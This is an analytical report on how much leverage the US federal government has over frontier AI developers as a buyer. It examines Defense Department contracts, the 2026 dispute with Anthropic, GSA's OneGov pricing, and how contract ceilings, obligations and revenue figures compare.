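# Federal AI spending and frontier developers' revenues: how much leverage does the government have as a buyer?

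## What does purchasing leverage over an AI developer mean, and how is it measured?

The United States government buys artificial intelligence (AI) from the same few companies that sell it to businesses and the public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, now part of SpaceX, train the most capable general-purpose models, and Meta competes with them. Policy writers call these companies frontier developers. In March 2026, while lawmakers were still debating rules for the industry, Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) reported that the Defense Department, the federal government's biggest technology buyer, was already making policy through its contracts.

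Purchasing leverage is a buyer's ability to change a supplier's conduct by threatening to stop buying or offering to buy more. Some people who want frontier developers to train and release models more carefully hope the government has enough leverage to make them do so.

A dispute in early 2026 tested the government's leverage as a buyer, though the government was pushing for fewer restrictions on how it could use AI. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes the events. In January, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (the administration also calls it the Department of War), ordered his staff to put an any-lawful-use term into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Such a term lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, whatever the developer's usage rules say. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous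 weapons. On February 27, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. The same day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

### What the developers sell, and who in government buys it

Frontier developers earn most of their money from monthly subscriptions to finished products such as chatbots and from charges for use, usually based on the number of tokens (fragments of words) the model reads and writes. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) names subscriptions and model use as the main sources of Anthropic's revenue. Customers can also buy Anthropic's models through Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud instead of from the developer, as Futurum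 Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes. An agency that already rents computing from one of them can add a model to the same account.

The Defense Department dominates federal AI buying. Brookings, a Washington research institute, counted 1,319 AI contracts there in 2026, against 134 at the Department of Health and Human Services and 71 at NASA. Those counts cover all kinds of AI, and most of it has nothing to do with chatbots. GAO, the audit office of Congress, lists veterans' services, improvements to weapon systems and administrative work among the uses. For frontier models, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, runs a program called OneGov. *AI Forces Agencies to Rethink Federal Procurement*, from GovCIO Media & Research, says the program pools agencies' purchasing power to negotiate government-wide discounts,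 which is also a form of purchasing leverage.

OpenAI sells to the federal government through several channels. TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, a consultancy's analysis, lists a Defense Department pilot worth up to $200 million, a GSA deal that gives agencies ChatGPT Enterprise for a year at $1 per agency, a place on GenAI.mil (a platform for 3 million military and civilian personnel), and access through Amazon to classified and unclassified work.

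An agency's leverage depends partly on how it buys. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that each contracting route divides rights and bargaining power between agency and supplier differently. Under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts, agencies buy AI as ordinary commercial software, largely on commercial terms. Much of the military's buying seems to use "other transaction" agreements instead, which fall outside that rulebook and contain whatever protections the two sides negotiate. A developer may also have no federal contract for a given use of its model. Anthropic's Claude model reached classified networks partly inside Maven Smart System, a product of the software company Palantir, and in a case like that the agency's money goes to Palantir first.

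### The argument for attaching conditions to purchases

Governments have long used their buying to pursue social aims, from support for minority-owned businesses to environmental standards. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) describes the hope that AI buyers can "change markets" in the same way, and adds that researchers know much less about how agencies choose AI systems in practice. In *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, Polsky and Doty (2024) write that buying may be among the government's most effective tools for regulating AI, and point to nearly $700 billion of federal purchases a year. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) extends the claim to large buyers in general, and cites the testing that medical devices must pass before sale in the United States as a model for what buyers could demand.

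That $700 billion is a poor measure of leverage over AI developers because it includes everything from fuel to aircraft. Fortune (2026) puts all federal technology spending at about $140 billion a year and says AI accounts for a fraction of it. If the government threatens to withhold business, a developer cares about the portion it would otherwise receive.

Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, gives the most detailed account of how a condition would work. An agency can make it a minimum requirement, which a company must meet to win the contract, or a factor that raises a bidder's rating without excluding others. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the second form often has the stronger effect at first, because companies start to adapt before anyone has announced a requirement.

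Tillipman's example is a 2026 executive order that invites developers to give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any licensing scheme, but nothing stops an agency from favoring bidders who take part, which gives a company that wants federal work a reason to accept the delay. OpenAI said within days that it would comply. Its response only suggests purchasing leverage, because Tillipman also offers explanations unrelated to sales: the companies could help write the unfinished terms, and a working voluntary scheme is a good argument against a compulsory one.

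A federal purchasing condition matters outside government only if the supplier extends it to its other customers. The standard precedent is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors found it cheaper to build one accessible product than to maintain a separate one for the government, and other large buyers began asking for the same accessibility documentation. Conditions also pass down the supply chain. The Department of Energy's 2026 clause on "unbiased AI" binds subcontractors at every tier. A contractor that certifies compliance risks a fraud suit if its supplier has not complied, so it has reason to demand the same terms from the model's developer.

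How well the precedent fits depends on what the condition covers. A developer can apply a rule about use to the government's copy alone, and OpenAI already sells a separate ChatGPT Gov. A rule about how a model is trained, or how long the developer tests it before release, affects every customer of that model. Safety advocates most want rules about training and testing, which are also likely to cost the developer far more than accessible menus cost a software vendor.

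In her March article, Tillipman doubts that contracts can substitute for legislation, because they bind only the parties that signed them and a supplier's remedies usually arrive after the disputed conduct. A February 2026 article in Lawfare argues that only legislation creates limits that survive a change of AI supplier or president. Both articles are about limits on what the military may do with a model, but the objection also applies to limits on developers, since a later administration can drop a condition that an earlier one imposed. Tillipman's June article gives a partial answer. The government's security reviews for cloud services began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to agencies and were eventually written into statute. Conditions in statute are much harder to drop than terms in a single negotiated deal.

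The other difficulty is that measuring leverage doesn't show what the government will use it for, and a buyer may want the opposite of safety rules. In 2026, GSA drafted its own any-lawful-use clause for civilian agencies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that the language could override the guardrails that vendors build into their models.

### The federal share

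The usual first measure of leverage is the federal share, which is a developer's revenue from the US federal government divided by its total revenue over the same period. If agencies account for 2% of a company's sales and all of them leave, the company directly loses 2% of its sales. The share gives a quick upper limit on the revenue a developer would lose if the government stopped buying, as long as no other customers left as a result. The actual loss may be smaller because developers are short of computing power and can sell some of the freed capacity to other customers.

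SpaceX and Anthropic differ widely on this measure. SpaceX told investors that good relations with government agencies were critical to its business. Anthropic put revenue from government agency contracts at less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters report in Mint on the prospectus for the company's share sale. That figure may include contracts with non-federal agencies, and it may leave out sales that reach an agency through Palantir or a cloud company.

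The government's share of a developer's revenue can be compared with that of large private customers. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers together produced roughly 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about 5% each on average, and that many of the company's customers could cut their spending at any time. A federal buyer with a 1% share would have less revenue to threaten to withdraw than a typical customer among those five.

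The federal share of a developer's revenue omits indirect losses, such as revenue from other customers who leave because of what the government did, a risk Anthropic warned investors about. It also counts a $1 license as one dollar, however many officials use it. For xAI and Google, the share depends on which businesses are counted as part of the company. xAI's federal share is very different from that of SpaceX, which also launches rockets for the government. The share also doesn't show whether the government can carry out a threat to drop a developer. Trump's order to drop Anthropic allowed six months for the change, and Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that officials would use government powers to keep it until they had a replacement.

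### Six sums that are easy to confuse

Press reports seldom give a federal share as defined above. They compare one figure for federal money with another for the developer's size, and the result depends heavily on which two figures they use. A hypothetical example shows how much.

Suppose an agency signs a three-year contract with a developer. The contract ceiling is $300 million, which is the most the agency may spend under the contract but does not commit it to spend anything. In the first year, the agency makes obligations of $90 million, meaning it legally commits to pay that amount. Its payments, the cash the developer receives that year, total $30 million.

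The developer earned $3 billion in revenue over the past twelve months, counting only sales for service it had delivered. It is growing fast and sold $460 million in the latest four weeks. Multiplying that by 13 to cover a full year gives a run rate of about $6 billion. Its valuation, the price investors put on the whole company, is $150 billion.

| The government's money | Against booked revenue ($3bn) | Against run rate ($6bn) | Against valuation ($150bn) |
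|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, $300m | 10% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Obligations, $90m | 3% | 1.5% | 0.06% |
| Payments, $30m | 1% | 0.5% | 0.02% |

Only the 1% in the bottom left corner approximates the federal share. Using the ceiling gives a figure ten times as large, which can make the government look powerful, and dividing by the valuation gives one a fiftieth as large, which can make it look trivial.

Some published comparisons treat contract ceilings as if they were spending. Fortune set Anthropic's $200 million Defense Department contract beside the $18 billion or more that the company expected to earn in 2026, which suggests that the contract was worth a little over 1% of annual revenue. But the $200 million was the most the contract could pay over two years. Brookings gives the "potential value" of the Defense Department's AI contracts in 2024 as $4.3 billion and calls this 95% of federal AI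 spend, though potential value is also a ceiling.

Run rates need the most caution because developers calculate them differently and grow so quickly. OpenAI multiplies all its revenue from four weeks by 13, according to The Information. Anthropic does that only for customers who pay by use and multiplies a month's subscriptions by 12, according to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026). Run rate can also be far higher than booked revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), gives the company's revenue as $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and $35 billion for the twelve months to the end of September. Annualizing that quarter gives about $67 billion, so any federal payment is about half as large a share of the annualized figure as of the year's actual sales. For sales through cloud companies, a developer can count the full price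 the customer paid or only what remains after the cloud company's cut. Futurum Group warns that this makes Anthropic's run-rate figures hard to compare with those of most listed software companies.

### What a valuation can and cannot show

Valuation is the weakest of the three denominators. It reflects all the profits investors expect a company to make in the future, so dividing one year's federal payments by it compares one year with decades. It also changes for reasons unrelated to sales. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83 a share and about $2 trillion when trading opened at $111.50, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Any ratio using valuation as its denominator therefore fell by about a quarter between the offer and the opening. The shares closed at just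 over $97, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

A fall in a developer's share price after a government threat would be a rough estimate of everything investors expect the threat to cost the company, including lost commercial customers. This estimate isn't available for February 2026 because Anthropic was still a private company with no daily share price.

A high valuation also makes it easy to raise money, which helps a company withstand the loss of a customer. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June, and its listing and a concurrent private share sale raised over $107 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would not bend to business or political pressure and that its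 stronger finances strengthened that resolve, though such a promise is easy to make on that day. Anthropic also has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, many of which it must pay whether or not it uses the machines. A developer with bills of that size can absorb the loss of one small customer far more easily than a general slowdown in sales.

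## How much has the Defense Department agreed to pay frontier developers?

The best-known figure for military spending on frontier models is the $200 million ceiling on each of four contracts announced on July 14, 2025. The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded them to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", the office said in *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). In such a workflow, a model carries out a series of steps toward a goal instead of answering one question at a time.

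The four ceilings add up to $800 million, and some journalists reported the total as planned spending. Task & Purpose, a military news site, wrote that the department was going to spend almost $1 billion. At signing, the department obligated about $8 million, or 1% of the ceilings.

### The terms of the four awards

OpenAI got its award a month before the other three companies. *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025*, a Defense Department notice of new contracts, lists the agreement's value as $200,000,000 and its initial obligation as $1,999,998. *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* lists the same two figures for each of Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC.

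AIQ Phase is almost certainly xAI's contracting company. The website Ithildin identifies it that way and lists the same registration codes as the federal award record. xAI is also the only one of the four announced winners not named in the notices.

HigherGov, a website that republishes federal award records, has an entry for each agreement: *HQ08832590012* for OpenAI, *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic, *HQ08832590013* for Google and *HQ08832590015* for AIQ Phase.

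| Developer | Ceiling | Obligated at signing | Total obligated on the award record | Record last changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $1,999,999 | March 31, 2026 |
| Anthropic | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million | August 15, 2025 |
| Google | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million | August 15, 2025 |
| xAI (as AIQ Phase) | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million | August 15, 2025 |

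Sources differ on how long the agreements last. Anthropic described its own as a two-year agreement, but the notices estimated that all four would be completed in July 2026, about a year after signing. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that OpenAI's schedule was short compared with many of the department's other large technology contracts, which spread their headline sums over several years or even a decade. OpenAI's end date has moved from June 2026 to June 2027, and HigherGov now lists the other three agreements as running to July 2027. Over two years, a $200 million ceiling allows an average of $100 million a year for each company.

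All four are prototype "other transaction" agreements, which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes as a legally binding way to fund research and development on new technology. The first $2 million for each company came from the department's research budget, so the department was paying for trials and had not promised to buy the results.

A successful trial can lead to a much larger purchase, though. On the day it announced OpenAI's award, the department gave the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton a contract worth up to $96 million for wireless networks for civilian mariners. The department awarded it without competition, under an exception for production work that follows a prototype agreement, and obligated $30 million at once. A developer deciding whether to put up with the department's demands would consider the chance of a similar follow-on contract at least as important as the first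 $2 million.

### What the department has committed since

A small first obligation is normal in defense contracting. In June 2025 the Air Force awarded a contract with a ceiling of $2.18 billion for new electronics in its T-6A training aircraft and obligated $8.8 million, or 0.4%. The department commits the rest as work proceeds, so a small obligation at signing doesn't mean that total spending will be small.

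Of the four records, only OpenAI's shows changes after August 2025. By March 31, 2026, nine months into the agreement, the total obligated had risen by one dollar, apparently as bookkeeping for the extension to 2027. HigherGov lists the potential value of the whole agreement as $1,999,999 and marks it fully funded. The $200 million figure appears on the page only in the text of the original announcement.

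The department may have spent very little under the agreement, and would have to amend it again before it could pay more. Or it may have paid for further work, especially classified work, through other contracts or in ways that never reach the public record. The first explanation fits the evidence better for the unclassified trials. For the classified work, the public record isn't enough to decide between them.

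The records for Anthropic, Google and xAI are too old to show whether more money followed. None of the four records lists payments, so even the $8 million is a commitment and may not equal the cash the companies received.

The military also buys from developers outside these four agreements. In October 2025, U.S. Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer networks, signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training". HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists its value as $3.5 million, all of it obligated. That is more than the recorded obligations under OpenAI's $200 million award. Including this agreement, the direct commitments in these records total about $11.5 million for the four companies.

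### What the agreements cover

The Intercept, a news site, sued for the contract papers and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes work that goes well beyond selling access to a model. The companies agreed to build prototypes for combat, intelligence, logistics and decision-making. They also agreed to brief officials on what their models can do and where the technology is heading, forecast risks from future models, and take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. Google would brief the department on how adversaries use AI and run seminars on responsible use.

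Much of this is staff time. If the department spent the full $200 million with one company, part of it would pay for engineers and policy specialists, who cost the developer far more per dollar of sales than serving an extra customer of an existing chatbot does. Google's award is broader. Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, lists cloud computing, Google's own AI chips and Agentspace, a product for running AI agents, among the things the department may use, so some of Google's ceiling could go to hardware and hosting rather than model use.

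Besides money, the department could give the companies test datasets built around military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI under the agreements. A company that knows what the military intends to buy has an advantage in the next competition. Obligation figures don't include this benefit, and a developer that loses its award also loses the benefit.

Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Outsiders can see that the work grew, but not what the department ordered or at what price.

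### The 2026 agreements for classified networks

In early 2026 the department set out to move these tools onto its classified networks, negotiating the change as a follow-up to the 2025 agreements. Talks with Anthropic broke down over limits on use, and the company lost its award as a result. OpenAI signed on February 27. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI's classified deployment was an update of its existing prototype agreement, so a total of defense deals should not count it as a second $200 million.

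The amendment did add new work. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including with combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. The Intercept gives no separate price for this work, and the March 31 award record, from a month after the amendment, shows no new money. The Intercept also reported follow-up agreements with Google and xAI, again without prices.

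On May 1, the department signed a broader set of agreements with seven companies. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) lists them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the startup Reflection AI. No value for any of the agreements appears to be public.

Even the nature of the deals is unclear. SiliconANGLE calls them procurement contracts, while the Associated Press' *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* (2026) describes deals to use the companies' technology on classified systems. A deal to use technology can set the terms of access and leave the spending to later orders. If that is what the department signed, it may have committed very little money despite announcing deals with many companies.

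Of the companies on the list, only Google, OpenAI and SpaceX are among the frontier developers whose conduct is at issue here. Nvidia makes chips, and Amazon and Microsoft are there largely to host models, including ones that other companies trained. Some of the three developers' income from the deals may be money that the department would otherwise have spent on Claude. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reports that ChatGPT and other systems will replace Claude on the classified networks. A switch like that raises a rival's sales without increasing the department's total spending on models.

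### Why most of the AI budget goes elsewhere

The department's budget for AI is far larger than any of these contracts. Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet* describes the fiscal 2026 request for AI and autonomy as "multibillion-dollar." Even if the request were only $2 billion, the $8 million the department first obligated to the four developers would be 0.4% of it.

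Much of the gap comes from the term "autonomy," which covers drones and other machines that steer themselves or pick out targets. Most of the cost of such a machine is hardware. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* mentions experimental drones that the Defense Innovation Unit, the department's link to Silicon Valley, has bought through fast-tracked contracts. Money for a drone goes to its manufacturer and to the makers of its sensors and chips. The software on board usually does a narrow task, such as recognizing vehicles, and has to work without a connection to a data center, so a general-purpose model from OpenAI or Google is often unsuitable.

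The department also pays companies that make AI usable inside the military. Project Maven began as a pilot to sift drone and satellite footage, which requires data feeds, storage, classified computers, screens for analysts and maintenance staff. The CDAO's 2025 announcement lists several platforms through which staff would use the newest models, including Maven Smart System, an analytics platform called Advana and an Army workspace that runs on Ask Sage's software. The model is one component of each platform, and the department pays for the rest whichever model it chooses.

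The budget doesn't separate model developers from everyone else, so any estimate of what could reach the developers has to start from the contracts. The low end is the $11.5 million of direct commitments. The high end would be $400 million a year, or $100 million a year per company, if the department spent the full ceilings of all four contracts over two years.

User numbers give a rough check on the high figure. SiliconANGLE, citing GeekWire, says that more than 1.3 million defense personnel have adopted GenAI.mil. At an assumed $20 per user per month, the military would pay all suppliers a combined total of about $312 million a year. The real price is probably much lower, since the government buys in bulk and developers have offered agencies steep discounts. A few hundred million dollars a year is therefore a generous estimate of all frontier developers' direct sales to the military, and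 the commitments on record are closer to $10 million. The May 2026 agreements could raise the total if they commit substantial additional money.

### Money that arrives through other companies

More defense money may reach frontier developers indirectly than through direct contracts. The 2025 award wasn't the main reason the military came to use Claude so widely. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) attributes that use to Anthropic's link with Palantir, which already had approval for classified work. According to *R&D World*, Anthropic joined Palantir and Amazon Web Services in November 2024 to bring Claude into secure government systems.

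Palantir then has to use part of what the department pays it to buy access to the model from Anthropic or the cloud company that hosts it. Federal records list the department's payment under Palantir because Palantir holds the contract. How much of the money reaches Anthropic depends on private agreements between the companies.

The military can also get models through cloud companies, and did so even while OpenAI banned military use of its models. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* explains that Microsoft had a license to OpenAI's technology and a contract with the department, so the military could use the models through Microsoft's Azure service. OpenAI's usage policies didn't cover that service. OpenAI could therefore have had military users, and perhaps some income from them, without a defense contract.

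Military spending on Google's AI models is harder to measure because Google also sells cloud services. In August 2025 a Navy command placed an order with the company for up to $6.8 million over three years and four months. HigherGov's *HC105023D0002-HC105025F0041* describes it only as "enterprise cloud offerings". An Army order for up to $3.7 million, listed in HigherGov's *HC105023D0002-W519TC25FA214*, is for Google cloud services at several security levels, including Secret, with no mention of AI models. Either order might include heavy use of Google's Gemini models or none. Counting both in full would overstate Google's model sales to the military, and leaving both out could understate them.

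Resellers are the third route. In September 2024 the Defense Health Agency bought tokens, software licenses and case studies from Ask Sage, which gives customers access to AI models through its own software. Federal Compass' *HT001524P0019* lists an obligation of $1.3 million, equal to the ceiling. The record bundles the tokens with the licenses and case studies and doesn't show which developers' models the agency used, although token-based pricing should make this the easiest kind of purchase to trace. It also lists the purchase under IT hardware, so a search for AI software could miss it.

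Company names can make payments hard to trace even when a developer sells directly. A search of the July 2025 notices for "xAI" would find nothing, because the award is under AIQ Phase. The May 2026 classified-network deal is with SpaceX. Elon Musk's companies have won more than $38 billion in federal contracts over the years, according to Mathews (2025), *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*. If the department pays for xAI's Grok model through a SpaceX contract that also covers other services, the price of the model may never appear separately.

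Canceling a developer's own contract is a limited threat because the developer can still sell to the government through Palantir, a cloud company or a reseller. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to close those routes as well.

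## How much do civilian agencies pay for the same models?

For about a year from August 2025, a civilian agency could give its staff ChatGPT or Claude for $1. Since October 2026, agencies have paid both companies for the tokens they use, at 40% to 50% below the list price. No figures for spending under these terms seem to be public yet. The best guide is a forecast from Anthropic that implies payments of about $0.67 billion a year, including those from state and local governments.

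Even part of that sum would be a large increase. In Brookings' figures for 2024, civilian agencies together accounted for 5% of AI contract value, or about $230 million. That figure is a ceiling and covers every kind of AI, so civilian agencies probably paid far less for frontier models.

### The first OneGov prices

GSA announced five nearly free AI deals between August and November 2025. The table combines its announcements with GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list that the agency last updated on November 25, 2026. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.)

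| Product | First price | First term | Eligible buyers | Terms in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | One year | Federal agencies | 50% off tokens since October 1 |
| Anthropic: Claude Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 per agency | Up to one year | Civilian executive agencies, Congress and the courts | 40% off tokens since October 27 |
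| Google: Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | Through 2026 | Federal agencies | Same price until February 28, 2027 |
| xAI: Grok | $0.42 per agency | 18 months | Federal agencies | Same price until March 2027 |
| Perplexity: Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | To March 2027 | Federal agencies | Same price until March 2027 |

Perplexity's product runs on several companies' models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, according to GSA (2025). Perplexity itself isn't a frontier developer. Google's first term comes from the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s GSA seals major Google contract*. "Through 2026" apparently meant through the government's 2026 fiscal year, because the offer was due to end on September 30.

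Anthropic's price was $1 per agency, although MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, and FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* both gave it as $1 per user. GSA used the words "Access for $1 Per Agency" when it announced the deal, and Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, a buyer's guide from the reseller that handled the orders, has "Price per organization". Poulson (2026), in *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*, reported one order consistent with that price, in which the Federal Communications Commission agreed to pay Carahsoft $1 for an 85-day pilot starting in July 2026.

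In May 2026 Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, making them available to about 3.4 million people (FedScoop, *OneGov AI deals are ending*, 2026). At $1 per user, the bill could have reached $3.4 million. If all the orders were for products in the table, 120 of them cost the government at most $120.

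An agency got only Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models for its dollar, not the larger Opus models, according to Carahsoft's guide. OpenAI offered unlimited use of its advanced models for only an extra 60 days, according to GSA. So an agency with heavy users still had a reason to buy more elsewhere.

### The protest against the $1 deals

The deals threatened the reseller Ask Sage, which filed bid protests (formal complaints that an agency broke contracting rules) against the ChatGPT and Claude deals on August 15, 2025. It argued that an unlimited license for $1 a year went against normal commercial practice and could lock agencies into one supplier, weakening later competition. It also said the products fell short of federal security or export-control rules. A week later GSA announced the Gemini deal, and Ask Sage protested that too, on largely the same grounds, according to Washington Technology's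 *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

GAO, which hears bid protests, dismissed the Claude protest on December 18 without deciding whether the price was lawful. According to GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), GSA hadn't awarded a new contract but had changed the price list on one Carahsoft already held. That contract was under GSA's schedule, a standing catalog from which agencies order, and covered products from more than 300 companies. GAO generally won't review a change to an existing contract because it considers that a matter for the agency.

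There is an exception for changes that go beyond the contract's original scope, but only a company that could itself have bid for the contract can use it. Ask Sage sells its own products through Carahsoft, so GAO considered it a supplier to the contract holder, with no right to object. GAO dismissed the ChatGPT protest the same day for the same reasons.

A company in Ask Sage's position therefore can't use a GAO protest to stop a developer from selling to the government at a nominal price. The other frontier developers would have had reason to complain about a rival's $1 price, but Google and xAI soon made even cheaper offers.

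### The change to token-based pricing

OpenAI was the first to replace its $1 offer. On September 10, 2026, GSA (2026) announced a 27-month agreement with a 50% discount on token use, starting on October 1. Agencies pay no platform fee and have no minimum order or spending commitment. OpenAI also waived the license fee of $15 per user per month that it normally charges on top of usage, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). The offer is also open to state, local and tribal governments, bringing the number of eligible public employees to about 23 million.

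Anthropic followed on October 27 with a 40% discount and no minimum purchase. The discount covers Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the programming interface that lets an agency's own software call the model. Agencies can buy directly now and should be able to get the discount through cloud companies within months. MeriTalk noted that GSA gave no end date at the time, but GSA's price list now gives an end date of January 2029.

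Under these terms, an agency whose use would cost $100,000 at list price pays OpenAI $50,000 or Anthropic $60,000. OpenAI's larger discount may not make it cheaper for a given task, because the cost also depends on each company's list price and how many tokens its model needs.

At least one state got a larger nominal discount than the federal government. In July 2026, the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) announced that state departments could buy Claude at a 50% discount. The federal government, a far larger potential customer, got 40% three months later. The two discounts are comparable only if they apply to the same products and list prices, but the comparison doesn't suggest that GSA got an exceptional price by buying for all agencies at once.

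Unlike OpenAI, Google hasn't switched to token pricing. It extended its Gemini offer from September 30 to November 15, and then to February 28, 2027, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. The price is still $0.47 per agency, and the deal includes 20% off the list price of Google's own cloud services, so Google can earn money from an agency's cloud account while charging almost nothing for the model. Carahsoft had told customers they would have to renew Gemini at a per-user price, but it had also described per-user pricing for ChatGPT before OpenAI switched to tokens.

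In August, GSA's Smeltzer warned agencies that prices would "eventually increase", FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* reported. The size of the increase is hard to predict. The analyst firm Gartner says suppliers don't make clear how they count and bill tokens, and Forrester, another analyst firm, says a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

The change also gives agencies more leverage. When an agency paid $1 however much its staff used Claude, canceling the order cost Anthropic $1 in sales, plus whatever the company hoped to earn from those users later. An agency that pays by the token can withhold everything it would have spent on tokens. Because there is no minimum, it can also cut its use to zero without breaking a commitment.

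### What the health department is buying

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave Claude to its workforce in December 2025, after the $1 offer began. In October 2026, with the offer about to expire, it announced plans to award Anthropic a contract without competition. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the contract would be a six-month "bridge" while HHS arranged something longer.

HHS did not publish the price of its sole-source award to Anthropic. FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions* reported that HHS used a simplified procedure meant for contracts below $350,000. If it used the procedure correctly, the award is worth less than a fifth of the $2 million that the Defense Department obligated to Anthropic when it signed their 2025 agreement. David Timm, a government contracts lawyer, cautioned that HHS might have used the wrong procedure.

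HHS said it needed Claude in particular to continue an existing service. Tillipman, the procurement scholar, told FedScoop that the notice described ordinary chatbot functions that other companies could provide. HHS had also disabled Claude earlier in the year after Trump's order, and Timm presumed that it had managed with other models. About a week after the notice, GSA announced the 40% discount, which gave HHS another way to keep Claude. The bridge contract may be small or unnecessary.

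Two other HHS plans could be worth more, though neither has a published value. In June 2026 the department sought "all-you-can-eat" access to advanced models for 1,000 heavy users, with room to grow to 10,000, in a notice titled *AI-Powered Advanced User Access Bundle Provision* (2026). It also plans a competition for a long-term agreement with several suppliers of frontier models, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*.

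Purchases like these mean that OneGov doesn't cover all civilian spending. HHS had also built Claude into Elsa, a chatbot for Food and Drug Administration staff, but moved it to Gemini after Trump's order. The $1 offer covered Anthropic's ready-made products, so the agency probably paid separately for Elsa's use of the model. Smeltzer has said some agencies used the OneGov offers to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA.

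### GSA's savings claims

GSA reports what agencies have saved through OneGov much more readily than what they have paid. Its reported savings for the whole program, which also covers ordinary software, were $800 million in March 2026 and passed $1 billion soon afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s OneGov Deals Headed Toward Long-Term, Scalable Programs* (2026). GSA put total savings at $1.68 billion in September, including about $1.4 billion from AI agreements, and at more than $1.8 billion in October, including about $1.6 billion from AI agreements. AI savings thus appear to have grown by more than total savings, although rounding could explain that.

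GSA published the September figure without a method or a list price, but it said the AI agreements had reached roughly 3.5 million federal employees. Dividing the figure by that number gives $400 per employee. The oldest deal had been running for 13 months, so the assumed price was at least about $31 per person per month.

That is twice OpenAI's normal license fee of $15 a month, which doesn't include usage. GSA may have added an estimate for usage, counted the full price of several chatbots for the same employee, or included AI products from other companies with OneGov deals, such as Microsoft. Any of these would make the total larger than the income frontier developers gave up.

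The bigger problem is that the savings depend on what agencies would have done without the deals. An agency that used to pay $1 million for a product and now pays $1 has saved almost $1 million, but one that would never have bought it at full price has saved nothing, even though it has received something valuable. Michael Lynch, GSA's deputy administrator, said OneGov as a whole had removed about 90% of the spending that was happening. Most of the AI savings can't have come from cutting existing spending. To save $1.4 billion that way, agencies would first have had to be spending at least that much on AI, six times the $230 million ceiling for all civilian AI contracts in 2024. Smeltzer herself described the AI deals as providing new technology.

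The $1.4 billion is therefore best treated as a rough estimate, at list prices, of the value of access that agencies mostly weren't buying before. It is a poor guide to what developers received, and it overstates what they lost by selling so cheaply, since few agencies would have paid full price for every employee.

### What Anthropic's estimate implies about payments

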